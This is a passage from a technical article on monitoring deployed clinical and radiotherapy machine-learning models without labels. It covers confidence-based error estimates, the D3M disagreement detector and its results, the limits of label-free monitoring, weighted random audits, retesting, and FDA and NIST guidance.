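Some signals occur by chance, especially when a hospital watches many charts. With 20 independent charts, one for each organ, at least one will cross its limit by chance in about one of every 22 rounds.

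The chart can stay flat while the model makes new errors, because it misses errors that every member of an ensemble shares. An unusual fall in the share of flagged cases is also worth investigating, since the model may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a classifier is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. For a batch with an average confidence of 88%, the estimated error rate is 12%. This assumes that the model is still calibrated on the new data, which is often untrue after a shift.

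Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose choosing a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. If a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 labelled cases, and exactly 100 of those cases have a confidence below 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If 180 of 1,000 new cases then fall below it, the estimated error rate is 18%.

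The threshold is set so that the number of labelled cases below it equals the number of errors, which is 100 here. Those 100 cases don't have to be the 100 errors, and the counts would match even if confidence were unrelated to error. The method relies on the counts still matching on new data. If the model starts making more errors at high confidence, the estimated error rate will be too low. In tests on image and text data with several kinds of shift, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

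Another approach reweights the labelled cases to resemble the new ones. Suppose a model fails on 5% of ordinary scans and 20% of scans with metal implants. If 20% of the labelled scans show implants, the overall failure rate is 8%. If 60% of the new scans show them, the estimated failure rate rises to 14%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual assumption behind this calculation, that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

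How an estimate fails depends on what it assumes. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence gave worse estimates as the mix of predicted classes shifted. An alternative that used the class proportions in the training data was less sensitive to the shift. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, which is still too coarse to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one.

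### D3M: looking for disagreement

An alarm can work without the exact error rate. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which is designed to detect when a classifier gets worse while ignoring harmless changes in its inputs. The idea is that many different models could fit the training data about equally well. On familiar cases, they mostly give the same answers as the deployed model. If some of them give different answers on new cases, the training data don't determine which answer is right, and the deployed model may be wrong.

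Searching for the model that disagrees most would take retraining each time, so D3M draws random alternatives:

1. Train a network whose last layer produces a distribution of possible class scores for each case. The deployed model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.
2. Take a random batch of familiar cases that the network did not train on, and draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch.
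3. For each set, compute the share of cases on which it differs from the deployed model. Keep the largest share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 batches to learn how large this maximum normally gets.
5. In use, compute the maximum for a batch of new cases of the same size. Raise an alarm if it reaches the level that only a chosen fraction of the familiar batches exceeded.

Only the training step needs labels, and the hospital doesn't have to keep the training data. The main tests used a false alarm rate of 10% per batch, so a hospital that checks one batch a day would get about three false alarms a month if nothing had changed.

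#### How often it detects a worse model

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where models were known to do worse: heart patients from other hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and lymph-node images from another hospital. The table gives the share of batches that set off the alarm. Detectron, an earlier method, retrains models during use to look for disagreement.

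| Data and method | 10 cases | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Heart disease, Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% | – | – |
| Photographs, D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Photographs, Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% | – | – |
| Lymph nodes, D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Lymph nodes, Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | – | – |

D3M needed batches of 100 to 200 to be reliable on all three. With batches of 50 heart patients, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs, so a hospital that trained one monitor could get one much better or worse than average.

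The averages also leave out every run with a false-alarm rate above 10% on familiar data. A hospital could apply the same filter, but the paper doesn't report how many runs it removed. More seriously, the researchers chose D3M's settings partly for their high detection rates and don't describe any separate shifted data for choosing them. A hospital has no examples of future deterioration to tune on, so it should expect lower detection rates.

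Nguyen and colleagues used the hospital records, from the GEMINI dataset, to test for false alarms. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed over several years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, but methods that measured only changes in the inputs often did. In another test, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell, and D3M raised alarms more often as the share of older patients grew. This shift was extreme, and the other methods detected it too.

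#### What an alarm means

D3M is closer to monitoring average confidence than its description suggests. According to the published formulas, it draws the alternative answers separately for each case, so a set of answers doesn't come from a single alternative model. At the standard setting, the chance that a drawn answer differs from the deployed model's is 1 minus the model's confidence. In a batch of 100 cases that all have 90% confidence, the average disagreement is therefore 10%, and the largest of the 5,000 disagreement values is usually about 22%. Errors made with high confidence hardly raise this maximum.

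The theory concerns an idealised version that searches all models with low error on the training distribution. It assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. If this rule is one of the candidate models, any real increase in the deployed model's error also increases its disagreement with that candidate.

The proof of the converse, that more disagreement means more error, fails because no real shift can meet its condition. It requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error on familiar data and κ limits how much the frequency of any group of inputs can change. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such group, so disagreement can rise by at most κ. An alarm therefore shows that the model's accuracy has become less certain, though it may not have fallen.

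The deployed model also has to be well trained. If it isn't, rival models may disagree with it as much on familiar cases as on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues show that the idealised method has little power to detect deterioration when this happens. D3M also needs a special last layer, so it can't monitor a language model that classifies cases by following a prompt.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

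Even a perfect monitor of inputs and uncertainty would miss a change in what counts as the correct answer. This could happen with radiotherapy targets, where the correct outline can depend on guidelines and clinical factors that are often not visible in the scan (De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*).

Suppose a network outlines 1,000 targets and 100 of the outlines fail. The clinic then adopts a guideline that adds a strip of tissue to the target. Those 100 outlines still fail, and another 100 now fail because they leave out the strip. The failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, but the scans, outlines and uncertainties are identical, so every label-free score stays the same.

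This is an instance of a general argument:

1. A label-free monitor uses only the new inputs, the model and labelled cases collected earlier.
2. Two worlds can be identical in all of these and still differ in the correct labels for the new inputs.
3. The monitor must then give the same result in both worlds, or have the same chance of an alarm if it uses random draws.
4. The model's error can be 10% in one world and 20% in the other.
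5. So no label-free monitor can report the error correctly in both.

A larger batch or a better uncertainty estimate doesn't distinguish the two worlds. Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, assumptions determine its accuracy on new data only if they also determine how likely each label is for each new input. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which proposes an estimator for clinical use, also warns that no guarantee can hold under arbitrary shifts.

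Even if a hospital assumes that only its patients have changed, because labelling rules rarely change without anyone noticing, there is still more than one possibility. Suppose 20% of patients have an infection, and fever occurs in 90% of infected patients and 20% of the others. A model that diagnoses an infection whenever a patient has a fever is wrong 18% of the time. Later, the share of patients with fever rises from 34% to 62%.

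If infections have become more common but cause fever as often as before, 60% of patients are now infected and the error rate falls to 14%. If instead the chance of infection is unchanged both for patients with fever and for patients without it, the error rate rises to 30%. The unlabelled data are the same in both situations, so the hospital can't tell from them whether the model has improved or become much worse.

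Comparing several models also requires assumptions. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate the accuracy of three yes-or-no classifiers from their votes alone, provided their errors are independent. The equations always have two solutions. If the true answer is "yes" in 30% of cases and each classifier is right 90% of the time, the pattern of votes is the same as if the answer were "yes" in 70% of cases and each classifier were right 10% of the time. Assuming the classifiers are better than chance selects the first solution. The independence assumption is harder to defend for networks trained on similar data.

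### Random audits

To find out whether the alarm is missing failures, a hospital needs labels for some recent cases, including some that the alarm didn't flag. If an expert checks 29 random unflagged cases and finds no failures, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate among unflagged cases is below 10%, because at a 10% rate the chance of finding none would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. If the sample contains one failure, it must include 46 cases in total to support the same conclusion.

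Labels are much easier to get for flagged cases, because staff review those anyway. In the dose study, the ensemble flagged 230 of every 1,000 segments, which caught 69 of the failures and missed another 70. If missed failures doubled to 140, staff who checked only flagged segments would still find 69 failures in 230, even though the overall failure rate had risen from 14% to 21%.

#### Why flagged cases bias the correlation

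A correlation computed only from flagged cases can be too high or too low. Among the ten invented cases used earlier to compare ranking measures, uncertainty and error had a Spearman correlation of 0.65. The three most uncertain cases had errors of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.40, which rose with their uncertainty. Labelling only those three would give a correlation of 1, because the calculation would leave out the confident error in case 4.

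In large samples, the correlation among flagged cases more often comes out too low, because their uncertainty varies less than it does across all cases. Suppose uncertainty and error follow bell curves with a true correlation of 0.6. Among the most uncertain 23% of cases, the correlation is about 0.34. A hospital that sees this lower figure might replace an uncertainty estimate that still works as well as before.

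#### Weighting the audited cases

Random sampling at known rates corrects this bias. Suppose staff review all 230 flagged segments and a random tenth of the 770 unflagged ones. They find 69 failures among the flagged segments and 7 among the 77 audited. Each audited segment represents ten unflagged ones, so the estimate is 69 + 7 × 10 = 139 failures per 1,000 segments. This estimate is unbiased, and the same weights can be used to recompute the correlation and the failure AUROC.

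The estimate is rough. If the segments were independent, 7 failures in 77 unflagged segments would be consistent with a failure rate of about 4% to 18% among all unflagged segments. The alarm could be catching anywhere from a third to two thirds of all failures.

Unlabelled cases can make a small audit more precise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few labels with many unlabelled cases in each round of monitoring. The basic form of this approach uses the audit to correct a label-free estimate. For example, if a label-free method estimates an 8% failure rate both for 10,000 cases and for a random audit of 200 cases, but 12% of the audited cases actually fail, the corrected estimate for all the cases is 12%. This approach uses labels only to measure the gap between estimated and actual failures, which varies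 less than the failures themselves if the label-free method is good.

The auditor should work without seeing the model's output or its uncertainty. De Biase and colleagues list automation bias, trusting a machine's answer too readily, among the clinical risks of automatic outlines. An expert who corrects the model's outline may leave in errors they would not have made drawing from scratch.

### When to test again

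Both the correlation and the threshold need retesting if the model is retrained, the way uncertainty is computed or summarised changes, or the correct answer is redefined. With a new scanner, imaging protocol or patient group, at least the threshold needs retesting, because the uncertainty values may shift even if the ranking of cases stays the same. If that test shows more missed failures than before, the correlation needs retesting too.

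A value above the control chart's limit is a reason to label cases from that batch. An audit can also trigger a new test. For example, if 9% of unflagged cases normally fail, a sample of 29 independent unflagged cases would include 7 or more failures by chance only about 1% of the time.

Some tests should happen on fixed dates even without a signal, because a change in labels alone doesn't produce one. Monthly audits of 29 unflagged cases add up to 348 in a year, which is enough for a useful estimate of the correlation when combined with the reviewed flagged cases. But a yearly average can hide a recent change, so the latest months also need separate counts.

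For some predictions, the labels arrive after a delay. A hospital that follows up patients after discharge learns within two weeks whether a forecast of 14-day mortality was right. It can use a label-free monitor for early warning and later check the model against the real outcomes.

### What regulators and standards bodies say

Recent official documents give little guidance on using uncertainty to monitor a model without labels. In January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs as important because it helps reviewers interpret them. The FDA suggested measuring this uncertainty with repeatability and reproducibility studies, which test whether a device gives consistent results. A network that makes the same mistake every time would pass, so these studies don't establish that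 uncertainty tracks error.

The draft's section on monitoring devices after they reach the market recommends plans for detecting changes in performance, but doesn't explain how to detect them without labels. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which isn't guidance, asks companies and hospitals how they monitor devices in use and what triggers a closer assessment. It doesn't mention uncertainty estimates or missing labels.

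A report on monitoring deployed AI systems by the US standards institute, NIST (2026), draws on three expert workshops and 87 papers. It focuses on generative AI rather than medical devices. Workshop participants identified measuring uncertainty as a gap, and one called recording the uncertainty of monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the report also lists collecting reliable ground-truth data as a difficulty.

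Research on synthetic CT for radiotherapy has similar gaps. In *Cone-beam CT-based synthetic CT generation for adaptive radiotherapy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that failure detection and quality assurance remain limited, and called for case-by-case uncertainty estimates when evaluating some of the methods.
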